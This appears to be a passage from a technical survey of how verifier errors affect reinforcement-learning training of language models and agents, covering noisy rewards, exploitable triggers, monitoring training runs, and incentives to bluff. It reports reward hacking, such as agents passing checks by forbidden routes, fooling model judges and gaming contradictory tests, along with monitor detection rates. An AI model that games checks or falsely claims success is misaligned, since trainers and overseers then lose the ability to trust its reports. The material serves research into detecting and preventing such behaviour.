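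Independent errors on individual episodes can create differences within a group where there should be none. Suppose all 16 episodes in a group succeed. Inverting every verdict produces 16 fails, which still leaves no differences to learn from. But if each verdict has a 10% chance of being wrong, there is an 81% chance that at least one episode is wrongly marked as a fail. If only one is, its advantage is −√15, or about −3.9, so training strongly penalises a correct solution. This probably matters most late in training, when many groups contain only successes.

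Neither experiment closely resembles a real verifier. An answer matcher that can't parse a notation fails the right answers along with the wrong ones, rather than inverting the group's verdicts. This often leaves the group with no signal. The matcher also repeats the mistake when the question comes up again, whereas a task that Plesner and colleagues inverted once would usually have correct verdicts later.

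### Wrong answers that stay wrong

Zhu and Kang studied persistent errors, starting from a claim by Shao and colleagues that a model trained entirely on wrong reference answers scored within 5% of one trained on correct answers. The wrong answers came from the model's own mistakes.

Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these answers by hand and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the matcher missed that two expressions were equal. They then used GPT-5 Pro to list the valid answers, a second model to compare them, and manual checks. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems with answers that were actually wrong.

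Training on those answers produced scores 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME problems and 8.5 lower on AMC problems than training on correct answers. The model did no better than one rewarded just for putting its answer in a box. When it had several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems than before training.

These errors are so harmful because the agent already tends to make them. In the order-cancelling task, suppose an order is still in the warehouse but the goal state wrongly specifies no change. The agent correctly cancels the order in 50% of episodes, leaves it alone in 30% and makes some other mistake in 20%. The verifier fails every success, so the false-negative rate is 100%. It passes 30 of every 50 failures, so the false-positive rate is 60%. J is −0.6 on this task, and every repetition trains the agent to leave the order alone.

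Average J doesn't distinguish persistent errors from random ones. A verifier that is perfect on three-quarters of the tasks and has a J of −0.6 on the rest averages 0.6, the same as a verifier with random error rates of 10% and 30%. The random errors tend to cancel out over many episodes, but the persistent ones keep reinforcing the wrong behaviour on a quarter of the tasks.

Zhu and Kang call the result a "confirmation bias loop". The model received 149% more reward on average for wrong answers than for correct ones, because training rewarded mistakes it was already making. Its output also became less varied, which made it less likely to find the right solution.

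A wrong reference that the agent never produces should do much less harm, because every episode in the group fails and there is no signal to learn from. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls such references "inactive" and those the model can produce "active". But when Zhu and Kang used random answers, such as whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. The model may have occasionally matched a random answer by chance, and a lone pass gets the largest advantage in its group.

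The amount of error matters as well as the kind. Zhu and Kang found an average loss of only 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong, and 9.8 points when all of them were. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% of the answers replaced, performance stayed close to that of clean training in most of the seven combinations of model and subject. Qwen models improved in mathematics and science even at 70%, presumably because the correctly marked tasks taught methods that also worked on the others. Llama was less robust and learned the wrong answers almost as quickly as the right ones.

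Ordinary human mistakes can cause large losses when there are enough of them. Zhu and Kang took 600 tasks from BIRD, a collection in which a model turns a question into a database query, and corrected 372 of them. They trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on both the original and the corrected tasks. Training on the original tasks gave 5.7% to 12.1% lower accuracy on a separately corrected test set. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to training an agent, because the model ran queries and refined them over several turns. It is also an extreme case, since 62% of the original tasks were wrong.

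Persistent errors can be fairly harmless when they don't favour a particular wrong behaviour. False positives did not become more common during training in Zhang's MBPP study, and Gupta and Joshi report that its weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on unseen tasks by only 0.20. Errors that an agent learns to cause are more dangerous.

The results of the two papers with opposite titles are mostly consistent where their conditions overlap. Training suffers little from occasional random errors but a lot from a high rate of persistent ones. The faults found in agent benchmarks, such as a hidden function name or an incorrect goal state, are closer to the persistent kind, so the tolerance seen with randomly flipped verdicts is a poor guide to agent training.

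### Why random rewards sometimes help

A verifier that tosses a coin has a J of 0, so training on its verdicts should teach a model nothing. Yet Gupta and Joshi report that Shao and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and the improvement mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of problems.

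Shao and colleagues attributed the gain to clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can change the probability of each token. They argued that under random rewards, clipping amplifies what the model already does most often. For this model, that includes reasoning in computer code, which happens to work well on mathematics.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead attributes the gain to contamination, meaning the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains. The prompt format also made the untrained Qwen model look weaker than it was, so part of the gain may have come from the model getting used to the format.

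*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both the clipping and the contamination explanations. It argues that clipping carries too little signal to explain the gain and mainly makes the output less varied, which helps if a model is already strong. Some models outside the Qwen family also improved. Its argument against contamination is weaker, because it shows that the training problems were new to the model, while the main concern is about the test problems.

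In October 2026, *Probe with Participation Trophies* added evidence that random rewards can strengthen abilities a model already has. It describes training a model with coin-toss rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. Adding an instruction to solve a mathematics problem sharply changed the outcome, although the rewards were still random. The instruction apparently prompted useful behaviour, and some of the random updates reinforced it.

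These explanations can all be partly right. In practice, a rising benchmark score doesn't prove that the verifier works. A control run with random rewards shows how much of the rise would have happened without a working verifier. In the coding experiments by Rad and colleagues, the run with a J of 0 was such a control, and it gained only 0.6 points.

### Correcting for known error rates

If an audit has measured the verifier's error rates, the trainer can adjust the rewards to compensate. *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives two ways to do this.

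The backward correction replaces each reward with

corrected reward = (reward − FP) ÷ J

If a verifier passes 10% of real failures and fails 30% of real successes, J is 0.6. The corrected reward is then 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5 for a pass and −0.1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ −0.17 for a fail. A real success averages 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 ≈ 1, and a real failure averages 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.17 ≈ 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. But individual rewards vary more, and the variation grows as J shrinks. With error rates of 40% and 50%, a pass would be worth 6 and a fail −4.

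Ordinary group normalisation cancels this correction, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes any constant shift and scale. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either leave out the division or replace the standard deviation with an estimate of its value under correct verdicts. They tested the version without the division on small models, using existing reward models as verifiers.

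| Verifier | FP | FN | Model trained | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath, on GSM8K | 2.0% | 39.2% | Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| AceMath, on GSM8K | 2.0% | 39.2% | Qwen3-0.6B | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM, on GSM8K | 21.6% | 32.4% | Llama-3.2-1B | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM, on GSM8K | 21.6% | 32.4% | Qwen3-0.6B | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| RM-Mistral, on coding tasks | 53% | 23.3% | Qwen3-0.6B | 9.0% | 10.5% |
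| RM-Mistral, on coding tasks | 53% | 23.3% | Llama-3.2-1B | 8.6% | 8.7% |

The gains are consistent, but the correction is simpler than it sounds. It uses one pair of error rates for all tasks, so without the division it multiplies every advantage by 1/J. This is equivalent to taking larger steps and weakening the KL penalty. A fair comparison would also tune the step size and KL penalty for the uncorrected run.

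The error rates also have to be estimated. To do this, El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training problems and made wrong answers by altering numbers in right ones. Such answers may be easier to reject than a model's own mistakes, which would make the estimated false-positive rate too low. Their conservative sample-size formula requires about 610 successes and 610 failures to estimate a J of 0.6 to within 20% of its value with 95% confidence. At 20 minutes each, labelling that many agent episodes would take one person about 400 hours.

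The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, FN. In its simplest form, it gives each pass a weight of FN and each fail a weight of −(1 − FN). With a false-negative rate of 30%, the weights are 0.3 and −0.7. A real success then averages 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. If the false-positive rate is 10%, a real failure averages 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.6, which is −J. The update still points in the right direction, and the weights never become very large because nothing is divided by J.

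In tests by Cai and colleagues, both corrections beat uncorrected training, and the forward correction learned faster and stayed stable under heavier noise. Gupta and Joshi report that when the verifier rejected correct answers because of their format, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

Both methods assume that errors are random given the true outcome. Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on data that violated this assumption because half the answers were persistently wrong. Even when given the true error rates, it did no better than standard training. Four other algorithms also failed to help, and all five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points lower than training on correct answers. On the uncorrected database tasks, the forward correction made one model significantly worse.

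An average error rate doesn't show which tasks have wrong answers. On the order with the incorrect goal state, the verifier's true J is −0.6, so a correction based on a positive average keeps pushing the agent in the wrong direction. Fixing this requires changing the answer itself. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* proposes replacing suspicious answers with the model's own majority answer during training, and reports gains of about 4% on active wrong answers. This works only where the majority is right, and in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, training on majority answers alone eventually made the reward jump and performance drop. For a few hundred valuable agent tasks, correcting the answers by hand is safer.

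### Choosing between a strict and a lenient verifier

A strict verifier makes more sense for tasks the agent rarely completes. When Rosset and colleagues ran the web-task judge WebJudge on a newer model, its false-positive rate fell from 22% to 7%, but its false-negative rate rose from 33% to 57% and J fell from 0.45 to 0.36. If an agent succeeds in 10% of its episodes, 25% of the passes from the original version would be correct, compared with 41% from the newer, stricter one. In groups of eight, assuming random errors, the original would keep 39% of the average signal and the stricter version 36%. The stricter version's updates would also be less noisy, so it could well be the better choice despite its lower J.

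A verifier can be too strict, because an agent can't learn from successes that never pass. If an agent succeeds on 13% of attempts, about two-thirds of groups of eight attempts contain both passes and fails under a perfect verifier. If the verifier rejects 70% of successes, only 27% of groups do. False negatives also tend to affect particular solutions, so training with a strict verifier may discourage one good method entirely while accepting another.

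The results by El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that J and strictness alone are not enough for choosing a verifier. AceMath was stricter than the other mathematics verifier and had a higher J (0.59 versus 0.46), yet both models finished uncorrected training with lower accuracy under AceMath. AceMath may have accepted more of the models' real mistakes than its very low false-positive rate on altered answers implied, or it may have rejected correct solutions that the models needed to learn.

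Experiments with model judges give some support to strictness. Plesner and colleagues trained with two judges that both recognised more than 90% of correct test results. The smaller judge accepted more wrong ones, and the model trained with it peaked at 0.704, compared with 0.871 for the model trained with the larger judge. Gupta and Joshi cite the paper as advice to put precision first, but Plesner and colleagues caution in the current version that each judge saw different programs and that the experiments can't separate the effects of accepting wrong results from those of rejecting correct ones.

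The stronger argument for strictness is that an agent may learn to produce false positives, which can raise their rate far above what an audit found. A strict verifier is therefore a reasonable default while the agent is weak, with reviewers rechecking a sample of the verifier's rejections. As the agent improves, false negatives make up a larger share of the rejections and deserve more of the reviewers' time.

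## Errors that the agent can learn to trigger

Random false positives don't depend on what the agent does, so it can't learn to trigger them. An exploitable error is a false positive that depends on something the agent does, such as using a certain word. The agent does this by accident, passes, and does it more often after the next update. The verifier's false-positive rate then rises, even though its rules stay the same, because a growing share of failed episodes contain the trigger.

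*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, explains why training is more vulnerable to such errors than other uses of a verifier. If a verifier only chooses among finished attempts, for example to filter a dataset, its errors average out. But during training, the agent searches for attempts that score well, so even one rare kind of wrongly scored attempt can make the verifier unusable.

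### How a rare error becomes a common one

Suppose an agent does the task in 20 of 100 episodes. In 2 of the 80 failures, it writes a phrase that makes the verifier pass the episode, so the false-positive rate is 2.5%. Training makes the 22 passing episodes more likely and the other 78 less likely. If it raises the probability of every passing episode by the same factor, the ordinary failures eventually disappear, leaving 20 successes for every 2 false passes. The agent now does the task 91% of the time, but every remaining failure contains the phrase, so the false-positive rate is 100%. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, call this idealised training a filter, because it changes how often the agent passes but not the proportion of passes that are correct.

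A random false-positive rate of 2.5% would also pass two failures, but they would have nothing in common for the agent to repeat.

The same error does more damage on hard tasks. If the agent succeeds in only 1 episode and writes the phrase in 2 failed ones, two-thirds of its passes are false. The phrase also works on every task, while a correct answer works on only one, so an agent that learns the phrase on easy tasks can also use it on hard ones.

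### Errors planted in a perfect verifier

In May 2026, Egashira and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested how different errors affect training. They used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly, and added one faulty rule at a time to the perfect verifier. Their two main models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, answered about 20% of problems correctly before training. Training ran for up to 500 steps, each with four attempts at 64 new problems. The table gives the share of correct answers on a separate set of 500 problems after training.

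| Faulty rule | Qwen | OLMo | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | |
| Pass half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Fail half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Fail right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Pass wrong answers less than 10% off | 69.2% | 54.3% | Stall |
| Pass any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Stall |
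| Pass any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

When the verifier rejected a format, the models stopped using it and then learned normally. Even a rule against answers in English, which at first rejected nearly all correct answers, only delayed learning. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo learned to write in a way that the language detector misclassified. False negatives do more harm when the agent can't avoid them. For example, an agent can't learn a subject if the verifier rejects every answer in it.

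Accepting near misses stopped the learning early. By about step 50, almost every wrong answer was close enough to pass, so most groups contained only passes and gave the models no differences to learn from. When Egashira and colleagues narrowed the range by accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer, the initial false-positive rate fell, but the models did worse, especially OLMo. The one-sided rule probably taught them to overestimate or underestimate.

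A model that has stalled in training can still have most of its ability. Under the "Certainly" rule, Qwen solved 90.0% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, close to the 91.0% it solved after training with the perfect verifier. But under the "python" rule, it solved 4.0%.

J, which predicts the effect of random errors, would not have predicted this collapse. The "python" rule never rejects a right answer, so its false-negative rate is zero and J can't be negative. In that case, the theory for random errors says the worst outcome is no learning, but both models ended up far below where they started.

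### Why one word stalls training and another destroys it

Under the "Certainly" rule, the models opened with the rewarded word and then reasoned mostly correctly. The "python" rule changed how they answered. They wrote something like Python code and followed it with an arbitrary number as its output, so training rewarded a way of answering that usually gave the wrong result.

To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger. They calculate every answer's advantage from the oracle's verdicts, then average the advantages of the answers that contain the trigger. A positive value means answers with the trigger are better than average. For example, in a group of eight answers with two successes, each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If a trigger appears in one success and two failures, its conditional advantage is (1.73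 − 0.58 − 0.58) ÷ 3, or about +0.19, compared with −0.58 if it appears only in failures.

The second factor is how often the untrained model already produces the trigger. The team chose 51 three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of OLMo's answers and trained one model for each, with a verifier that passed any answer containing the phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final accuracy | What the model learned |
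|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% | To use the phrase in correct working |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% | To use the phrase in correct working |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% | To repeat the instructions instead of answering |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% | To answer correctly without the phrase |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct reasoning, and training stalled. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse if they were frequent but did almost no harm if they were rare. The small group size may explain why rare phrases did so little harm. When a phrase appears in 6% of answers, about 78% of groups of four answers don't contain it. Training on those groups reinforces ordinary correct answers, which rarely include the phrase, so the phrase can disappear before false passes make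 it common.

These two factors are more useful for explaining a run afterwards than for choosing a verifier in advance, because calculating them requires knowing the trigger and having oracle verdicts. They also depend on the model. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", so that rule had no effect on it, but it collapsed at most of the thresholds tested when the verifier accepted near misses. A trigger also has to work reliably, since the models didn't exploit "python" when it earned a false pass only half the time. The main results still held for a model with 32 billion parameters.

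Initial frequency also predicts how soon exploitation becomes common less reliably outside these experiments. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) did 325 training runs on coding tasks with known loopholes and recorded how long it took for at least half of the episodes to exploit them. Models that exploited a loophole more often at the start did not always reach that point sooner. Putting easy tasks first could make models reach it sooner, as could training with more episodes per task, probably because a larger group is more likely to contain a rare exploit.

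### Leaky tests that did little harm

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), the MBPP study mentioned earlier, found errors that lasted throughout training and did little damage. Zhang set the main hypotheses and the criteria for judging them before collecting the data. One set of models trained on 250 Python tasks with the original tests, about three per task, and another trained on the same tasks with about 105 automatically generated tests per task. The main model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained five times with each set of tests, for 400 steps per run.

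The original tests added 8.4 points to training reward but lowered scores on 292 unseen tasks by only 0.2 points. The statistical upper limit on that loss was 0.75 points, half the maximum Zhang had decided in advance to count as negligible. False positives' share of passes barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. Runs of 800 steps with two other models also showed no growth in this share, although for one model the test could easily have missed a rise of four points.

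One reason is that false passes rarely had an advantage over real ones. If a group contains both a correct program and a wrong one that passes, they get the same reward, so training doesn't favour the wrong one. All the passes were false in only about 12% of the groups that had any. The mistakes that training selected were also ones the untrained models already made. For 9 of the 11 most persistent sources of false positives, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' false passes as among the trained models'.

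The mistakes also had little in common. All 55 confirmed wrong programs at the largest persistent source were different. A wrong program that passes the tests for one task is useless on the next, whereas "python" worked on every problem in the ETH Zurich experiment.

Li and colleagues tested whether this could explain the difference, using a tiny network and 64 multiplication problems. Their verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each problem. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the false-positive rate fixed. Before training, about 13% of the network's accepted answers were wrong. Training cut this share to 2.5% when every problem had its own wrong answer. When all 64 problems shared one, the share after training averaged 16%, though the runs varied widely and the median was 11%. The effect was much stronger with the group-based training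 that developers normally use, where the share rose by 66 percentage points.

The effect comes from using one network for all the problems. When the verifier accepts a wrong answer on one problem, the network becomes more likely to give that answer on others, and when the verifier rejects it, the network becomes less likely to do so. When every problem had its own copy of the network, it no longer mattered whether problems shared a wrong answer.

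Li and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis about language models, and they have not measured how widely errors were shared in the earlier studies. Zhang's false positives also held steady, whereas the narrow errors in the small network became rarer. But the idea fits both sets of results better than the error rate does. It also suggests that agent developers should worry most about faults in shared code, such as a state check that passes whenever nothing changes, because an agent can use the same behaviour to pass many tasks.

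### The kind of error matters more than its rate

In their October 2026 review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of an error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning, and errors that the agent can't exploit either lower accuracy gradually or do limited harm. Exploitable false positives can make training stall or collapse even if they are rare at first. Among errors of the same kind, the rate still affects how much accuracy the agent loses.

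The evidence comes from a narrow range of experiments. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most used mathematics. Few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, and several important results come from a single run or a single pairing of model and judge. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards, but it doesn't examine which errors lead to which outcomes.

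Gupta and Joshi also write that no training studies of agentic verification exist yet. This is slightly too strong, since several teams have trained agents with verifiers of different quality. Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, had a model audit a collection of command-line tasks, and the model found faults in more than 60% of them. Agents trained on a random sample of the tasks did worse than agents trained on a filtered set. In one faulty task, the agent had to fix a C++ program that calculates a route. The program kept timing out, so the agent wrote the answer file with Python, which the instructions forbade. The agent passed because the verifier checked only that the C++ program existed and that the answer was right.

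That comparison can't isolate the effect of verifier errors, because the filtered training also penalised agents for repeating steps without making progress. *Gaia2* (2026) provides more direct evidence that agents exploit errors. During training on search tasks, an agent learned to produce text that led a model judge to pass its failed attempts, until an extra check stopped it. But nobody has repeated the ETH Zurich experiment with agents by planting known errors in a perfect verifier and measuring the effect.

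### Watching a run for verifier trouble

Training reward rises both when an agent learns the task and when it learns to trigger the verifier's errors, so it can't be used to tell the two apart. The most useful check is to have an oracle judge a small random sample of recent episodes and plot the result beside the training reward.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain why an access-control system had allowed or blocked a request. An exact oracle could calculate which facts had mattered, but the verifier checked only whether the cited facts were enough to determine the decision. After 150 training steps, the verifier's score was 0.940, while the oracle's score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the oracle's score instead raised that score to 0.871.

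The gap doesn't have to be zero. If s is the agent's success rate, then

training reward − oracle reward = (1 − s) × false-positive rate − s × false-negative rate

With a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, training reward is 4 points above the true success rate when the agent succeeds in 20% of episodes and 8 points below it when the agent succeeds in 60%. If the error rates stay the same, the gap (training reward minus true success rate) should therefore shrink as the agent improves and then turn negative. A gap that grows while training reward rises suggests that false positives are becoming more common. Even a constant gap is worth investigating if the agent seems to be improving quickly.

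A sudden loss of variety in the agent's outputs is another warning sign. Gupta and Joshi describe training against a vulnerable model judge in which 94% of the outputs became the same short phrase. In another experiment with a judge, 5 of 10 runs collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly to outputs with no content. Successful training also makes outputs more alike, so someone needs to read the repeated ones to check whether they do the task.

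Some exploits are harder to see. In the access-control experiment, the model learned to list more facts because the verifier didn't penalize irrelevant ones. One late explanation cited eight facts when only three mattered. The explanations remained unremarkable in length, so a monitor that tracked only length would have missed the change. Comparing recent passes with passes from the start of the run can help reveal any feature that has become much more common.

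The third sign is a rising false-positive rate on fresh episodes from the current agent. Reviewing passes is a quick way to notice a change. Suppose 10% of passes were false at the last audit. If that share hadn't changed, a new sample of 50 passes from different tasks would contain 11 or more false ones less than 1% of the time, so finding that many would justify a full audit.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) dates the start of exploitation to the first training step at which the gap between the two rewards and the share of high-scoring outputs with the shortcut both exceed set thresholds. Requiring both reduces false alarms, but the method works only if someone already knows the shortcut. Gupta and Joshi report that models in that study began exploiting planted judge biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited two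 of the eight.

A large gap present from the start calls for a different response than one that grows during training. In Zhang's study, training reward was too high throughout because the tests were weak, but the agent wasn't getting better at passing them with incorrect solutions. Sampling the untrained agent on the same tasks helps to distinguish the two cases. If it makes the same mistakes as often as the trained agent, training probably hasn't taught them.

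### What repair achieves

An audit before training can find many of the weak tests and takes little compute. Zhang took 16 attempts per task from the untrained model and counted how many of the programs that passed the original tests failed the longer set. Tasks with more of these failures also produced more false positives in training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The 18 worst of the 250 tasks accounted for about half of the false positives. Some of these apparent false positives were due to faults in the longer tests, so both sets needed repair. Training with the longer tests removed the inflated reward but barely improved the model.

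Counting false positives isn't enough to decide what to fix first. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed equally many accepted wrong answers. Removing a wrong answer shared by every problem left the network with 98.7% accuracy, while removing wrong answers specific to single problems left it with 90.9%. At a higher learning rate, the difference averaged 38 points. Training reward was at least 0.97 after either repair, so it would not have shown which had worked. For agents, a fault that the same behaviour can exploit on many tasks should usually be fixed before a larger number of unrelated faults.

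Repairing a model judge may remove only the weaknesses its developers know about. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge whose developers trained it to resist known attacks. The average number of false positives in a run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the earlier collapses recurred. But a new search found attacks that succeeded 9% to 31% of the time.

If the verifier can't be repaired, an oracle can replace it for some of the training steps. Egashira and colleagues found that with the oracle used once every 10 steps, training that would otherwise have stalled was mostly just delayed. With the "python" rule, this schedule only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required the oracle every 2 steps.

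In most cases the models kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then passed everything, so the models learned only from the oracle's steps. Training therefore took longer, and the false-positive rate still rose to 100%. A model trained this way would be just as able to exploit the faulty verifier if the oracle's steps stopped.

For agents, using an oracle for even one step in ten may be impractical. Each step in this experiment had 256 episodes. At 20 minutes each, one person would need about 85 hours to judge them, so in practice the oracle would have to be a stronger automatic verifier. It would also need different weaknesses from the first verifier, because a trigger that worked on both would earn a reward at every step.

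## What agents learn to do when success is uncertain

An agent can learn bad behaviour even if no special word makes the verifier pass a failed attempt. Often the agent can't do the task, or can't tell whether it has, and the episode still has to end. It can claim success, satisfy the check by a route the instructions forbid, or stop without doing anything. It can also admit failure, ask a question or report that the task is faulty. Training favours whichever of these earns the most reward on average.

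### What a bluff is worth

Suppose an agent can't do a task and claims success anyway. The verifier accepts the bluff with probability f, which earns the agent 1, and otherwise the agent loses c. Admitting failure earns a. Then

average reward of a bluff = f − (1 − f) × c

and honesty pays only if

c > (f − a) ÷ (1 − f)

Under ordinary pass-or-fail scoring, a caught bluff and an honest admission both score 0, so bluffing has the higher expected score against any verifier that it sometimes fools. If a bluff has a 10% chance of passing, a pass scores 1, and an admission scores 0, honesty has the higher expected score only when the penalty for a caught bluff is more than 0.11.

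The necessary penalty rises quickly with f. The original WebVoyager judge passed 45% of failed web episodes, so by this formula the penalty for a caught bluff would have to be at least 0.82. For Rosset and colleagues' judge, which passed 1%, a penalty of just over 0.01 would be enough. Both penalties are probably too low, because f should be the false-positive rate among failed episodes in which the agent claims success. These rates cover all failed episodes, and model judges tend to accept an agent's claim that it succeeded.

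When training compares episodes within a group, it reinforces the behaviour with the higher average reward. Suppose eight episodes attempt an impossible task. Five bluff, the verifier accepts one of the bluffs, and three admit failure. With no penalty for rejected bluffs, the accepted bluff gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven episodes get −0.38 each. The five bluffs average +0.23, so training moves the agent towards bluffing and away from admitting failure.

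With a penalty of 0.5 for each caught bluff, the accepted bluff gets +2.32, the caught ones −0.77 and the admissions +0.26. Bluffs now average −0.15, so the agent does better by being honest. But the accepted bluff is still the most strongly reinforced episode in the group. If it contains something the agent can repeat, f will rise and the penalty will no longer be enough.

### When giving up pays

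Credit for admissions also discourages bluffing, but it can teach the agent to give up too soon. If an admission earns 0.3 and a failed attempt earns 0, an agent with a 20% chance of success does better by quitting. It may abandon any task that it has less than a 30% chance of completing.

If b is the average reward of a bluff and p is the agent's chance of success, an attempt that ends in a claim of success is worth p + (1 − p) × b. Quitting pays more when

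p < (a − b) ÷ (1 − b)

With f at 0.1, no penalty and a at 0.3, the agent gains by abandoning tasks it has less than a 22% chance of completing. Penalties have the same side effect. If admissions earn nothing and the penalty for a caught false claim is 0.5, the threshold is 26%. Since nobody knows f exactly, a cautious trainer will set the credit or penalty higher than necessary, which makes the agent abandon more tasks it could have completed.

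An agent that can check its own work largely avoids this problem. It can try first and report failure only if the attempt didn't work. This earns p + (1 − p) × a on average, which is never less than it would earn by quitting at once. In the order-cancelling task, the agent can look up the order again after cancelling it. The incentive to quit is strongest when the agent can't check its work, or when an attempt uses so many turns that none are left for an honest report.

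Even a small credit for admitting failure is a problem on very hard tasks. If no episode in a group succeeds and only one admits failure, that admission gets the largest possible advantage, as any lone partial credit would. If this happens often enough, every episode in a group gives up immediately, and the agent no longer makes the attempts that might have taught it the task.

The same arithmetic applies to asking questions. Suppose a request has two readings and the verifier accepts only one, so a guess earns 0.5 on average. If nobody answers questions and an episode that ends with a question earns 0, training teaches the agent to guess. If a simulated customer answers and the agent then succeeds 90% of the time, asking earns 0.9 on average. An agent can learn to ask about everything if questions carry no penalty, but subtracting 0.1 from the reward for each question would discourage only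 those that raise the chance of success by less than ten percentage points.

An agent that does nothing is still rewarded on every task the verifier passes without any work, and an agent that is likely to fail can expect a better reward if it causes the attempt to be voided. Fixing the rules for passes and voids removes these two incentives more reliably than adding penalties does.

### When tests contradict the instructions

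The calculation predicts what behavior a scoring rule encourages, but measuring that behavior requires tasks that an honest agent can't pass. ImpossibleBench, from October 2025, uses contradictory coding tasks of this kind. Zhong and colleagues told the agents to follow the task description, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty test.

GPT-5 passed 54% of the tasks based on SWE-bench that had an added contradictory test, and 76% of those in which one expected value had changed. It cheated much less often on single-file programming problems, passing only 2.9% of those with one changed value.

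The wording of the instructions strongly affected results on the single-file problems. Under the loosest instructions, GPT-5 and o3 both passed more than 85% of the problems with contradictory tests. Under the strictest, GPT-5 passed 1% and o3 passed 33%. Their scores on the ordinary versions of the problems showed no statistically significant difference across instructions. The wording mattered less on the larger SWE-bench tasks, where looser instructions raised GPT-5's pass rate from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%.

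In these runs, an agent that failed the tests got feedback and had to keep going for a fixed number of turns. When agents could instead end the episode by flagging the task for a human, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. Both OpenAI models had already been told to stop if a test was wrong, but they seem to have also needed an action that ended the episode.

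The flag slightly lowered performance on ordinary tasks. Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero but lowered legitimate performance more than the flag did, because the agents lost useful feedback. During training, a verifier can score agents on hidden tests and still give them other tests to work with.

Detecting cheating afterwards was harder. Monitor models caught 86% to 89% of cheating episodes on the single-file problems but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. If a training run relied on such monitors to penalise cheating, f would be between 0.35 and 0.58 on the SWE-bench tasks. The penalty for a detected cheat would then have to be above 0.54 to 1.38, depending on the detection rate, for honest failure to earn more reward on average than cheating.

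These 2025 models were tested after training, so the results show that they had the habit but not which rewards produced it. Offering a flag to a trained model also differs from training one with that option. Here, no reward depended on the flag, so agents had no reason to overuse it.

### How often current agents cheat

More recent models cheat at widely different rates. The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged across 25 scenarios. The first four rates below come from the tracker, which covered 20 models in December 2026. The last rate, the highest of all the models tested, comes from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

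| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

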